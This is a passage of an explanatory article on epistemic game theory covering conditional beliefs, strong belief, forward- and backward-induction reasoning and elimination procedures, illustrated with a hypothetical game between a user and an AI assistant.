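# What an AI system must believe about other agents' rationality in a sequential interaction

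## Sequential choice and conditional belief

In a sequential interaction, agents act in turn and can respond to at least part of what the others have already done. Negotiations work this way, as do most exchanges between a person and an AI assistant. An agent's best choice at any point depends on what the others will do next, which in turn depends on what they want, what they expect and how well they reason. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, usually assumes that the agents are rational. Epistemic game theory, a branch that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) dates to the 1980s, studies that assumption. Theorists in this branch build models that specify what each agent believes about the others, including whether they are rational, and work out which choices follow.

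When agents take turns, one may see another do something it was certain would not happen. It must then act on a new belief about the agent it misjudged, a difficulty that does not arise when agents choose simultaneously. For an AI system, the misjudged agent might be a user, a developer or another AI system. "Belief" here means only the probabilities that guide a system's choices, whether or not the system has a mental life.

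### The outside-option game

The Battle of the Sexes with an outside option is a small game that illustrates the whole difficulty. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) report in *Epistemic Game Theory* that Kreps and Wilson credited it to Elon Kohlberg. The payoffs below are standard, but the story about a user and an AI assistant is made up.

A user has to compare several suppliers for a client and can either work alone (Out) or bring in the assistant (In). Working alone is worth 2 to each of them. If the user brings in the assistant, each prepares half of the comparison, as a table or as prose, without seeing the other's half. If the formats differ, the halves do not fit together and both get 0. If both choose a table, the user gets 3 and the assistant 1. If both choose prose, the user gets 1 and the assistant 3. The assistant's numbers represent whatever its training has led it to pursue, which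 is assumed here to favour prose.

| After In | Assistant picks L (table) | Assistant picks R (prose) |
|---|---|---|
| User picks T (table) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| User picks B (prose) | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The user's payoff comes first in each cell. A payoff measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The scale also ranks gambles between outcomes, so an agent facing uncertainty can compare its options by their average payoff.

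Theorists draw such a game as a tree. The tree starts from a single point, each branch is a possible move, and the payoffs are at the tips. An information set is a point at which an agent must choose, described by everything the agent knows about the play so far. The user has two information sets, one at the start and one after In. The assistant has one, where it knows that the user chose In but not whether the user is picking T or B.

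A strategy specifies what an agent would do at each of its information sets. The assistant therefore has two strategies, L and R. The user strictly speaking has four, because even a strategy that chooses Out must specify which format the user would pick after In. The two that choose Out lead to the same result whatever the assistant does, so game theorists usually merge them and write the user's strategies as Out, In-T and In-B.

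The definitions assume perfect recall, meaning that agents remember what they have learned and done. The Stanford entry uses Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver to show what can go wrong without it. The driver wants to take the second exit of a highway (worth 4), must avoid the first (worth 0), and can drive on to a motel (worth 1), but cannot tell the exits apart. When planning in advance, the driver does best never to turn off, which guarantees 1. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be either one, calculates an average of 2 for turning off, and abandons the plan. An assistant that has lost the earlier part of a conversation may be in a similar position. The outside-option game avoids this problem because neither party has anything to forget.

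If the user thinks the assistant will pick L with probability q, In-T is worth 3q on average, which beats the 2 from working alone only when q is above 2/3. In-B, where the user comes in and picks prose, is worth at most 1, so it is worse than working alone whatever the user believes about the assistant.

### Updating a belief and revising it

Suppose the assistant initially gives probability 0.80 to Out, 0.18 to In-T and 0.02 to In-B. It then learns that the user has chosen In. In-T and In-B had a total probability of 0.20, so the assistant now gives T a probability of 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9.

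Let p be the probability the assistant gives to T. Picking L yields 1 if the user picked T, an average of p. Picking R yields 3 if the user picked B, an average of 3(1 − p). L is better only if p is greater than 3/4. When p is 0.9, L averages 0.9 and R averages 0.3, so the assistant should pick L, the table, although it would have preferred prose. This choice is fairly sensitive to how the assistant first divided the small probability it gave to In between In-T and In-B. If it had started with 0.14 on In-T and 0.06 on In-B, p would have been 0.7, and prose would have been the better choice, by 0.9 to 0.7.

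A conditional belief is the set of probabilities an agent would hold at a given information set, including one it does not expect to reach. A full collection of them, one for each information set and suitably linked, is a conditional probability system. Dekel and Siniscalchi credit the notion to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in work of 1955. As Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, define it, such a system assigns a number μ(A | C), the probability of A given C, for every event C that the agent might observe, subject to three conditions:

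1. μ(C | C) = 1. The agent is certain of what it has observed.
2. For each C, the numbers μ(A | C) form an ordinary probability distribution: none is negative, and across all the possibilities they sum to 1.
3. If A is a special case of B, and B of C, then μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) × μ(B | C). This is the chain rule.

In the example, C is the starting point before any move, B is the event that the user chooses In, and A is the strategy In-T. The chain rule then gives 0.18 = 0.9 × 0.20. If B has positive probability at C, dividing by that probability gives the ordinary conditional probability of A given B.

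Now suppose the assistant initially assigns probability 1 to Out, but the user chooses In. Conditioning would give 0 / 0, which is undefined. The chain rule doesn't determine p either, because it becomes 0 = p × 0, which holds for every p between 0 and 1. Systems with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 after In both meet all three conditions and share the same initial belief, but the assistant would pick L under the first and R under the second.

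Game theorists therefore separate two kinds of belief change. An agent updates its beliefs when it observes an event to which it had assigned positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines the new beliefs. If it had assigned the event probability zero, it must instead revise its beliefs, forming what the textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) calls "brand new" ones. It then goes back to updating until it observes another event it had ruled out.

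An agent can avoid dividing by zero by giving every possibility a positive probability, but this does little to settle what it should believe after a near-impossible move. If it assigns 0.9998 to Out, 0.00018 to In-T and 0.00002 to In-B, then after observing In it assigns 0.9 to In-T. With the two small numbers swapped, it assigns 0.1. Its belief therefore depends on the ratio of two probabilities that it had almost no occasion to get right, and it still needs a way to choose that ratio.

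Economists adopted conditional probability systems because they wanted plans that remain sound after unexpected events. Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) studied games in which players exchange messages through a central mediator. An ordinary equilibrium in these games ensures only that no player expects, at the outset, to gain by misreporting or disobeying. Myerson used a conditional probability system to state the stronger requirement that no player could ever expect to gain by doing so, even after an event of probability zero.

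### Choosing well at every point

A strategy is sequentially rational if it is a best reply to the agent's conditional belief at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out. Dekel and Siniscalchi stress this restriction. A user who stays out never has to pick a format, so whether that user's strategy is sequentially rational doesn't depend on which format they would have picked. Some stricter definitions, including the one behind sequential equilibrium, also require best replies at information sets the strategy rules out.

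The definition can rule out a plan even when the assistant is certain of Out. At the start of the game, L and R are equally good plans, because the assistant expects to get 2 without using either. But neither plan prevents the user from choosing In, so the definition also requires the plan to be best given the belief the assistant would hold after In. Only L meets this requirement if p is 0.9, and only R does if p is 0.1.

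*Sequential Games* proves that a strategy that is best at one information set is still best at any later one the agent thought it might reach. The later belief is the earlier one restricted to the cases still possible and rescaled, so any change that improved the strategy later would already have improved it earlier. The strategy therefore needs a fresh check only at information sets the agent had ruled out.

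Sequential rationality alone rules out few strategies. A strategy is justifiable if at least one conditional probability system makes it sequentially rational. By a theorem in the same textbook, a strategy fails this test exactly when, at some information set it can reach, another plan (possibly a random mixture of plans) does better whatever the other agents do. In the outside-option game, only In-B fails, because Out always beats it, so Out, In-T, L and R remain. Predicting more than that requires assumptions about what the agents believe about each other.

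*Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares three versions of the conditions on beliefs. The loosest requires only that agents update whenever they can as play proceeds. The middle one, which matches the definition above, also requires that the same information about others produce the same belief about them, whatever the agent itself has done. The strictest requires agents to revise as if they could condition on any conceivable fact about the others' behaviour. All three yield the same predictions when agents reason about one another's rationality, because whether a strategy is optimal depends only on beliefs at points the strategy can reach. The paper adds that the choice may matter when an analyst also restricts beliefs to suit a particular setting. Outside such cases, the formal framework is agreed, and the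 important disagreements are about what agents believe after a surprise.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The user's reason for coming in, if there was one, depends on what the user expects the assistant to do. A user who is fairly sure of L gains by coming in and picking T, while one who expects R does better alone. To interpret In, the assistant therefore needs a belief about the user's belief about the assistant, which is a higher-order belief. The sequence of beliefs can continue, since the user may in turn have views about how the assistant will interpret the move.

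An analyst cannot specify the levels of a player's beliefs separately. Dekel and Siniscalchi give the example of two players who each choose heads or tails and want to match. Suppose the analyst learns that the first player thinks the second is equally likely to choose either side, and equally likely to be sure that the first will choose heads or sure that the first will choose tails. The analyst still cannot tell whether the first player thinks the second is rational. The first player may believe that the second chooses heads exactly when expecting heads, which is rational, or exactly when expecting tails, which is not. To tell which, the analyst needs the joint probabilities that the first player assigns to the second's choices and expectations.

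Since such hierarchies have no last level, theorists represent them with type spaces, a shorthand that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967–68. A type space lists the belief states, called types, that each agent might be in. Each type has probabilities over the other agents' strategies and types, and these probabilities determine every level of the hierarchy. In sequential games, each type has a conditional probability system instead of a single set of probabilities, so the type space also specifies how an agent would revise its beliefs.

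Battigalli and Siniscalchi build a type space for this game. In the terms of the story, one type of user is certain that the assistant will pick R, and another is certain that it will pick L. One type of assistant is sure at first that it faces the user who expects R and that this user will work alone. If the user chooses In anyway, this assistant becomes sure that the user is picking B, and it picks R. Another type of assistant is certain throughout that the user expects L and will play In-T, and it picks L. Both types of assistant satisfy every condition given so far.

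The same list shows that whether a strategy is rational depends on the type of the user who plays it. In-T is rational for the user who expects L but a mistake for the user who expects R, because that user expects a payoff of 0 from it and could have had 2. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell these two users apart.

Dekel and Siniscalchi regard types as only a modelling device, but they hold that the beliefs that types represent should be measurable, at least in principle, through the bets an agent would accept. This standard suits AI systems well enough, since one can offer a system choices between bets without settling what goes on inside it.

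### What it means to call a counterpart rational

An AI system deals with three kinds of counterpart: the developer that trains it and can change it, the user who gives it tasks, and other AI systems that it works with or bargains against. Any of them is rational if it chooses well given its own goals and beliefs, even if those goals are bad or those beliefs are false. A developer who wants an early release and wrongly trusts a safety test is rational to skip a second one. A user who mistakenly believes that the assistant will insist on prose is likewise rational to work alone. Another company's AI sales agent may be rational in steering customers towards products they do not need. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage that the Stanford entry quotes, treats the acts of other agents as "just facts about an uncertain world". On this view, their goals matter to the decision-maker only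 as evidence about what they will do.

*Sequential Games* adds a second component to rationality, which is that agents carry out their plans. A user who decides on a table and then clicks the wrong button has planned well but lacks this second component. An observer can therefore also explain a move that makes no sense as a slip in carrying out a plan.

The outside-option game assumes that both parties know all the payoffs, but an assistant seldom knows a real user's goals that well. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's framework lets each agent have private information about its own payoffs, so an unexpected move can also be a sign that the observer was wrong about the other agent's goals.

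Suppose the payoffs are known, there are no slips, and the assistant starts out certain that the user is rational and that the user expects it to pick R. Together these beliefs imply that the user will work alone. If the user instead chooses In, the assistant has to give up at least one of them because, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out, In is compatible with either belief alone but not with both. If the assistant keeps believing that the user is rational, it must conclude that it was wrong about what the user expects. If it keeps its view of what the user expects, it must conclude that the user is not choosing rationally. It can then no longer rule out B, and prose may be the better reply. The three conditions on conditional beliefs allow either response. In *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, Battigalli (2026) asks about this same game whether one should go on believing that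 someone is rational after they do what a rational agent was not expected to do. The main positions disagree on the answer.

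## Keep assuming rationality until the evidence rules it out

An assistant that is surprised by In can still treat the user as rational and look for a reason behind the move. Playing In and then choosing prose is always worse for the user than working alone, so a rational user would play In only to choose a table. The assistant should therefore pick L. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means treating past moves as purposeful and using them to predict unseen moves.

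Theorists often apply this reasoning to an equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to each other, and ask how the players would interpret a departure from it. Some suppose that the player who departs believes, wrongly, that the players are in a different equilibrium. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, asks why the explanation has to be another equilibrium, and why the agent who moved should be wrong rather than the observer. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, had already asked what follows from the players' rationality and information alone, without assuming an equilibrium. The resulting theory is called extensive-form rationalizability, where "extensive form" is the technical name for the game tree.

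Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*, reduces Pearce's theory to three assumptions. First, players maximize their expected payoff and update by Bayes' rule whenever they can. Second, they believe the others are rational unless observed moves contradict this. Third, the first two assumptions are common knowledge when the game begins, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

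### Strong belief

Battigalli and Siniscalchi made the second assumption precise. An agent strongly believes a claim if it is certain of the claim at the start and stays certain as long as what it has observed does not rule the claim out. They describe such a claim as a "working hypothesis". Stalnaker independently proposed much the same notion, which he called "absolutely robust belief".

In symbols, let E be the claim, let h be a point the game might reach, and let μ be the agent's conditional probability system. The agent strongly believes E if

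μ(E | h) = 1 for every h, including the start, that is compatible with E.

Let E be the claim that the user's strategy is either Out or In-T, the two that a rational user could choose. Once the assistant observes In, only In-T and In-B remain possible. Because In-T belongs to E, the observation is compatible with E, so an assistant that strongly believes in the user's rationality must still be certain of E and therefore of In-T. This sets p, the probability of T after In, to 1, where the conditions on conditional beliefs had allowed any value from 0 to 1.

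Once the evidence refutes a claim, strong belief in it requires nothing further. For this reason strong belief does not obey conjunction, a rule that ordinary certainty does obey. An agent that is certain of A and certain of B is certain of "A and B", and the reverse also holds. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show how strong belief breaks the rule with two claims about the user in the outside-option game:

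- A: the user is rational.
- B: the user initially expects the assistant to pick R.

In is compatible with A and with B, but not with both together. An assistant can therefore strongly believe A or B, but not both, because after In it would have to be certain of two claims that can no longer both be true. It can, however, strongly believe the single claim "A and B". It is certain of that claim at the start, and after In refutes it, the assistant may keep A, keep B or give up both.

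Strong belief also fails monotonicity, the rule that an agent who believes a claim also believes whatever it implies. "A and B" implies A, but an agent can strongly believe "A and B" without strongly believing A. Evidence can refute "A and B" without refuting A, and strong belief in "A and B" doesn't require the agent to keep believing A after that. So it matters whether an agent strongly believes each hypothesis separately or only their conjunction.

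### Degrees of strategic reasoning

An agent is rational in the weakest sense if its strategy is a best reply to some belief. A stricter definition requires that belief to be *reasonable*, meaning one in which the other players are rational too. Battigalli's 1996 paper uses a well-known example to show the difficulty that the stricter definition causes.

Ann and Bob are about to play a Battle of the Sexes. They get nothing unless their choices match. One match is worth 3 to Ann and the other, which Bob prefers, is worth 1 to her. Before they choose, Ann may burn an amount of money x, somewhere between 1 and 2, while Bob watches. The forward-induction argument then goes as follows:

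1. If Ann burned the money and settled for the match worth 1, she would end up below zero, and she could have avoided that by not burning. So if Bob sees her burn it, he should expect her to aim for 3, and he should go along.
2. Burning therefore gets Ann 3 − x, which is more than 1. It would be irrational for her to keep the money and then settle for 1.
3. So if Bob sees her keep the money, he should again expect her to aim for 3. Ann gets 3 and burns nothing.

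If keeping the money brings Ann 3, burning it is irrational whichever match she aims for, so the conclusion seems to leave Bob no reason to trust the inference in step 1 if he does see her burn it. Battigalli answers that irrationality comes in degrees. Burning the money and aiming for 3 is a best reply to at least one belief Ann might hold about Bob, while burning it and settling for 1 is a best reply to none. Bob should therefore treat the first plan, which is less irrational, as infinitely more likely. Battigalli calls this the best-rationalization principle, under which a player always believes that the others are following one of the most rational strategies that fit what the player has seen.

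Battigalli and Siniscalchi define the degrees in terms of strong belief. Numbered from one, they are:

- Degree one: the agent is rational.
- Degree two: the agent is rational and strongly believes that the others are rational.
- Degree three: the agent has degree two and strongly believes that the others have degree two.

Each further degree adds strong belief that the others have the degree just below it. An agent that has every degree satisfies "rationality and common strong belief in rationality". It starts by believing that the others have every degree too. If their moves rule this out, it believes they have the highest degree still consistent with those moves, until later moves rule that out too.

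The definition combines the claims at each degree because strongly believing several claims together is not equivalent to strongly believing each one separately. A more obvious definition would require everyone to strongly believe that the others are rational, separately to strongly believe that the others strongly believe this, and so on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game from Phil Reny's work to show that these separate requirements can contradict each other. In the game, Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop or let play continue.

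| Move | Who decides | Payoffs if that player stops (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Ann | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Bob | 0, 3 |
| – | Nobody stops | 4, 0 |

Ann can get 3 immediately, so her only reason to continue is the hope of getting 4. She gets 4 only if Bob continues at move 4, where he would be giving up 3 for nothing. So if Ann continues, she can't both be rational and strongly believe that Bob is rational. If Bob strongly believed that she is rational and, separately, that she strongly believes he is rational, he would contradict himself as soon as she continued.

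If Bob instead treats the two claims as a single belief, Ann's move shows him that they can't both be true, and he falls back on the claim that she is rational. He infers that she is hoping for 4 and will continue again. His best reply is to continue now and stop at move 4, which gives him 3 instead of the 2 he would get by stopping immediately. Ann believes that Bob is rational, so she expects at most 2 from continuing and stops at move 1.

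### The elimination procedure

An analyst can find the strategies that survive this reasoning without describing anyone's beliefs about beliefs. The procedure, in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's version, runs in rounds:

1. Start with every strategy of every player.
2. In each round, keep a strategy only if it survived the previous round and is sequentially rational for some conditional probability system that passes a test. At every point that the others' surviving strategies can reach, the system must give those strategies probability 1.
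3. Repeat until a round eliminates nothing. The remaining strategies are the extensive-form rationalizable ones.

The outside-option game takes three rounds.

| Round | User's strategies left | Assistant's strategies left | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Out, In-T, In-B | L, R | |
| 1 | Out, In-T | L, R | In-B pays the user at most 1, and Out pays 2 |
| 2 | Out, In-T | L | After In, only In-T is left, and against it L pays the assistant 1 and R pays 0 |
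| 3 | In-T | L | Against L, In-T pays the user 3 and Out pays 2 |

The user comes in, both prepare tables, and the payoffs are 3 and 1. An assistant that has followed the argument to the end expects In from the start, so nothing surprises it. Round 2 still depends on a surprise, because it concerns what the assistant would conclude if it had expected the user to work alone.

The inference also depends on how much the user gave up by coming in. Suppose working alone were worth only 0.5. A user who thought R very likely would then do best with In-B, so In-B would survive round 1. Out would not survive, because one of the two formats always gives the user at least 0.75 on average. The procedure would then eliminate nothing more, and the assistant would learn nothing from In about which format to expect.

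Battigalli's 2026 lecture gives an equivalent procedure that compares only payoffs. In each round, the analyst applies the payoff test for justifiable strategies described earlier, considering only the strategies that remain. For nearly all payoffs, this gives the same result as the older method of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. *Sequential Games* illustrates the exceptions with the same outside-option game. It shows that if the assistant's payoff of 1 from matching tables is replaced with a number v, the two tests give different results for L only when v is exactly 0.

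### What the theorem says

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's main theorem shows that the strategies that survive round n of the procedure are exactly those that agents with degree n of reasoning could choose, and that the strategies that survive every round are exactly those consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality. No agent with those beliefs would choose an eliminated strategy, and an agent would choose any given surviving strategy under some set of such beliefs.

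The theorem holds in any belief-complete type space. A type space is belief-complete if, for every conditional probability system an agent could have over the others' strategies and types, it contains a type with that system. Battigalli and Siniscalchi had shown earlier that every finite game has such a space.

To see why the theorem needs this, suppose we remove the user who expects L from the earlier type space, leaving only the user who expects R. That user is rational only if they work alone, so In contradicts their rationality. Strong belief in the user's rationality then no longer restricts what the assistant believes after In. The assistant can conclude that the user is picking B and reply with R, which makes Out consistent with forward induction. Only the list of possible users has changed, not the payoffs or the definition of strong belief. In some settings the shorter list is the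 right one, such as when a known convention fixes what everybody expects. *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) analyses this case.

The theorem also bears on an old complaint, made by Reny, Kaushik Basu and others, that the theory contradicts itself. Pearce's players reason about each other's rationality even at points that no rationalizable strategy can reach. The critics objected that rationality can't be common knowledge at such a point, because the players get there only if it isn't. Battigalli replies in the 1997 paper that the theory assumes more than common knowledge of rationality in one respect, since the players share a ranked list of fallback hypotheses, but less in another, since they need to believe the whole theory only at the start of the game. He proves that Pearce's eliminations and this ranked list produce the same strategies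 in every round.

### The case for the position and the case against

The case for forward induction is that people and other agents usually have reasons for what they do. If one explanation makes a move sensible and another makes it foolish, an observer who gives them equal weight ignores what it knows about the agent. Without forward induction, the assistant's choice after In depends on how it happened to divide a tiny or zero probability between In-T and In-B. Strong belief replaces that arbitrary split with a reason, at least when some explanation is rational and its rivals are not.

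However, the theory makes some predictions that even its proponents find hard to accept. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate, and each does better in that round by refusing, whatever the other does. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the theory predicts no cooperation at all. It also predicts that a firm facing a known number of would-be competitors cannot deter the later ones by fighting the early ones. Battigalli (1997) calls both predictions unintuitive and notes that conventional equilibrium theories share them.

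A more specific objection is that the theory requires a great deal of agreement about how others revise their beliefs. Battigalli wrote in 1996 that the players may have "a coherent and common view" of the degrees of rationality, and the argument about burning money depends on that view. In the outside-option game, the assistant's inference in round 2 requires fairly little, only the belief that the user isn't choosing something plainly worse than Out. The user's inference in round 3 is more fragile, because the user must be confident that the assistant would interpret the choice of In this way and not attribute it to confusion. Suppose the user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of this, and that otherwise the assistant will pick R. In is better for the user only if the chance is above two-thirds, so the user works alone. Longer games require more of these beliefs, and a doubt at any level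 can change the answer.

It may also be unclear whether the belief in rationality should take priority over other beliefs, as it always does under the best-rationalization principle. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, gives an example in which Ann considers bribing Bob, a public officer. Bob has said that he would report her, in which case she would lose 2. If he accepts, they can both gain 1, unless Ann repents and talks to a prosecutor, in which case Bob would lose 3. Ann offers the bribe anyway. Bob may conclude that she is rational and didn't take him seriously. She will then go through with the plan, so he does better to accept. Or he may keep believing that she expected him to report her. Her offer was then irrational and she might well repent, so he has reason to report her. Catonini thinks the second response is plausible when the expectation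 comes from a firm social convention, and the first is more likely when it comes only from talk.

When there are more than two agents, theorists also have to decide whether a surprise from one should affect beliefs about another. In an example from Battigalli's 1996 paper, Ben bets on which of two options Nat will choose, and may later switch his bet for a small fine. Abi tries to guess what Ben will do each time. Ben learns nothing new about Nat, so Abi should expect him to stick with his first bet. Pearce's version of the theory allows Ben to switch, because an unexpected guess by Abi frees him to change his mind about Nat. Battigalli proposed a stricter condition that prevents this. The later version by Battigalli and Siniscalchi imposes no independence at all, so one agent's irrational move can end the belief that the others are rational. Catonini prefers that agents keep believing in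 each agent's rationality for as long as that agent's own moves allow. The choice of condition therefore affects whether an AI system working with several people and other AI systems can stop assuming they are all rational after one of them acts irrationally.

The most important practical objection is that an assistant following this position will interpret mistakes and malfunctions as plans. As Battigalli notes in the lecture, even surprising behaviour counts as evidence about what the other agent is planning. But a user may open the assistant by accident, or a software fault may open it. An assistant that strongly believes in the user's rationality will not consider either possibility while a rational explanation remains, however common accidents are. In the outside-option game this does limited harm. Suppose that users who come in deliberately pick T, and users who come in by accident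 are equally likely to pick either format. L is then the better reply as long as fewer than half of all arrivals are accidents. The harm would be greater where acting on a supposed plan could have serious consequences, or where accidents are common and deliberate choices rare.

Someone who knows how the assistant reasons might also try to exploit it. Battigalli (1997) discusses whether a player could profit by pretending to be irrational, so that the other player stops assuming they are rational and responds in a way that benefits them. The theory doesn't allow for this, because the observer will interpret the pretence as a rational move whenever it can. Battigalli concedes that the theory leaves out such manipulation or, at best, "sterilizes" it.

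Uncertainty about what the user wants also weakens the inference. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's procedure allows for this uncertainty by eliminating combinations of a strategy and a set of payoffs. If the assistant cannot exclude a user who values matching prose at 3, then In-B is rational for that user. Playing In therefore no longer shows that a table is coming, and strong belief in rationality again does not determine p.

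Battigalli and Siniscalchi write that their theorem "should not be viewed as providing unqualified support to extensive-form rationalizability". They intend the theorem to show what the procedure assumes, so that anyone who wants to use the procedure can judge whether those assumptions suit the case. They also decline to name any version of forward induction as the right one.

They illustrate the caution with a Centipede game, which has the same four moves as Reny's game but different payoffs. With Ann's payoff listed first, stopping gives (1, 0) at move 1, (0, 2) at move 2, (3, 1) at move 3 and (2, 4) at move 4. If nobody stops, they get (5, 3). The theory predicts that Ann will stop immediately, as in backward induction, although both would do better if the game ran to the end. She stops because she expects Bob to stop at move 2. If he saw her continue, he would lower the degree of rationality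 he attributes to her by exactly one. He would still think she believes he is rational, so he would expect her to stop at move 3, which would give him 1 instead of the 2 he gets by stopping first. If he lowered it by one more degree and believed only that she was rational, he could expect her to continue at move 3. He would then do better to continue and collect 4 at move 4, and if Ann foresaw this, she would have a reason to continue at move 1.

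## Expect rational choices from now on, whatever has happened

In the Centipede game, Bob's best move depends on how rational he still thinks Ann is after she continues. Backward induction avoids that question by solving the game from its last move to its first. At move 4, Bob would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so he would stop. At move 3, Ann would then get 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so she would stop. At move 2, Bob can expect only 1 from continuing, so he stops and takes 2. Ann's reason for continuing at move 1, whether accident, optimism or confusion, makes no difference because the calculation uses only the moves that remain.

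Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved a theorem about games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. If the players' rationality is common knowledge when such a game begins, and no payoffs tie, play follows backward induction. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, later proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

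The theorem assumes a demanding kind of rationality, which Aumann calls substantive: each player would choose rationally at every point where they might have to move, including points they know play will not reach. Bob, for example, would stop at move 4 if play got there, although nobody expects it to. Aumann counts a player as irrational at a point only if, before play begins, they know of another strategy that would give them a higher payoff from that point on. Ken Binmore and others object that rational players need not keep to backward induction once somebody has departed from it.

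*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) showed that a weaker assumption is enough to conclude that the first player in the Centipede game stops immediately. Players need only choose rationally at the points that play actually reaches, given what they know when they get there. Suppose this is common knowledge at the start, and consider the furthest move that play could still reach. If it isn't the first move, the player who moves just before it knows that the other will stop there. The earlier player would earn more by stopping first, so play could not have got that far. The argument requires no assumption about what players would do at unreached points. However, it relies on the payoffs of the Centipede game, and in other games of perfect information the weaker assumption does not always lead to backward induction.

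### Belief in future rationality

Backward induction starts from the last mover, but the outside-option game has no single last mover, because the user and the assistant pick their formats without seeing each other's choice. *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality* (Perea, 2014) extends backward induction to such games through a condition on beliefs. An agent believes in the others' future rationality if, at every information set, it is certain that they will choose well, given their own beliefs, whenever they move at the same time as the agent or later.

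At information set h, agent i may give positive probability to a strategy-type pair for agent j only if the strategy is best for that type at each of j's information sets that the strategy can reach and that coincides with h or follows it. Common belief in future rationality also requires the agent to be certain, at every information set, that the others believe in future rationality, that they are certain everyone else does too, and so on.

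The definition does not restrict beliefs about why earlier moves happened. No observed move can refute belief in future rationality, since it concerns only choices still to come, whereas strong belief in rationality lapses once the evidence contradicts it. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) compares the two positions and identifies a technical advantage of this one. An agent with common belief in future rationality never has to consider agents who lack it, so a finite list of types is enough and the type space need not be belief-complete.

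The definition makes the timing of moves matter even when nobody can observe it. Suppose the user could also choose a slide deck after In, and a deck was worse for them than a table whatever the assistant did. If the user picks a format at the same time as the assistant or afterwards, the assistant must rule out the deck. If the user has already picked, the assistant may suspect that they picked the deck by mistake, even though it has the same information about the format in both cases. Perea shows that extensive-form rationalizability is not sensitive to timing in this way.

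### The backward dominance procedure

Perea's procedure for finding the surviving strategies is called backward dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other agents do, and a random mixture of strategies can also dominate. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each information set, list the strategies of every player that could lead there.
2. In each round, look for strategies that something strictly dominates at an information set of the player concerned, given the strategies still on that information set's list. Delete each one from that list and from the lists for all earlier or simultaneous information sets, but leave it on the later lists.
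3. Repeat until a round deletes nothing. The answer is whatever remains on the list for the start of the game.

In the outside-option game there are two lists.

| | List for the start | List for the point after In |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | User: Out, In-T, In-B. Assistant: L, R | User: In-T, In-B. Assistant: L, R |
| After round 1 | User: Out, In-T. Assistant: L, R | User: In-T, In-B. Assistant: L, R |
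| After round 2 | No change | No change |

In round 1, Out dominates In-B at the start, so In-B is deleted there. The deletion does not carry forward, so In-B stays on the second list. On that list, the user does better with T against L and with B against R, so both remain possible, and L and R both remain reasonable for the assistant. The user may therefore stay out, expecting R, or come in and pick a table, expecting L. Perea describes a version of the forward-induction procedure that differs only in deleting strategies from later lists as well. That version would remove In-B from the second list, and the assistant would have to pick L.

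By Perea's theorem, backward dominance finds exactly the strategies that agents could choose under common belief in future rationality, provided the theory does not also require them to update by Bayes' rule. Adding that requirement leaves the same four strategies here, but the assistant can then reasonably choose prose (R) only if it had completely ruled out In. The assistant is certain at the start that the user is not planning In-B, so any positive probability it gives In must belong to In-T, and after In it will be certain of a table.

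Analysts using backward dominance can delete strategies in any order and reach the same result, because a strategy they overlook in one round can still be deleted later. The order can change the result of the forward-induction procedure. In one of Perea's examples, deleting a single strategy too late reverses the prediction for one player. Two AI systems analyzing a game separately would therefore have less to agree on in advance if both used backward dominance.

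### Plans and slips

An AI system can expect a sensible format from a user who has just done something that looks foolish. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, explain how by separating what an agent plans from what it does. They represent a plan as the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour. Planning is optimal if the agent works backwards from the end of the game, choosing what is best at each point given its beliefs about the others. Rationality again requires both optimal planning and consistency, which means carrying out the plan.

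Their version of backward induction also requires *belief in continuation consistency*. At every point, each agent is certain that the others will carry out their plans from then on, whether or not they have done so before. An unexpected move is then a one-off failure to carry out a good plan. Suppose the user expected the assistant to pick R and planned to work alone, but opened the assistant by accident. Once there, a user who still expects R does best to pick B. The assistant can treat In as a slip, expect B and reply with R, so the user's original reason for staying out was sound.

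Battigalli and De Vito prove that if agents plan optimally, believe in continuation consistency, and are certain at every point that everyone else does too, then they use backwards rationalizable strategies. These are the strategies that survive an elimination procedure based on the same idea as Perea's, with Bayesian updating included. In games of perfect information without relevant ties, they are the backward-induction strategies. The proof doesn't assume certainty about anything that play could disprove, since a move can show that somebody failed to carry out a plan but not that the plan was bad.

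### The trembling hand and sequential equilibrium

The idea of treating surprises as slips goes back to Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). Selten had earlier proposed what is now called subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a game in its own right. This condition can leave behaviour unchecked at unreached information sets that do not begin such a part. Selten therefore assumed that every player might slip, or "tremble", so that play could reach any point.

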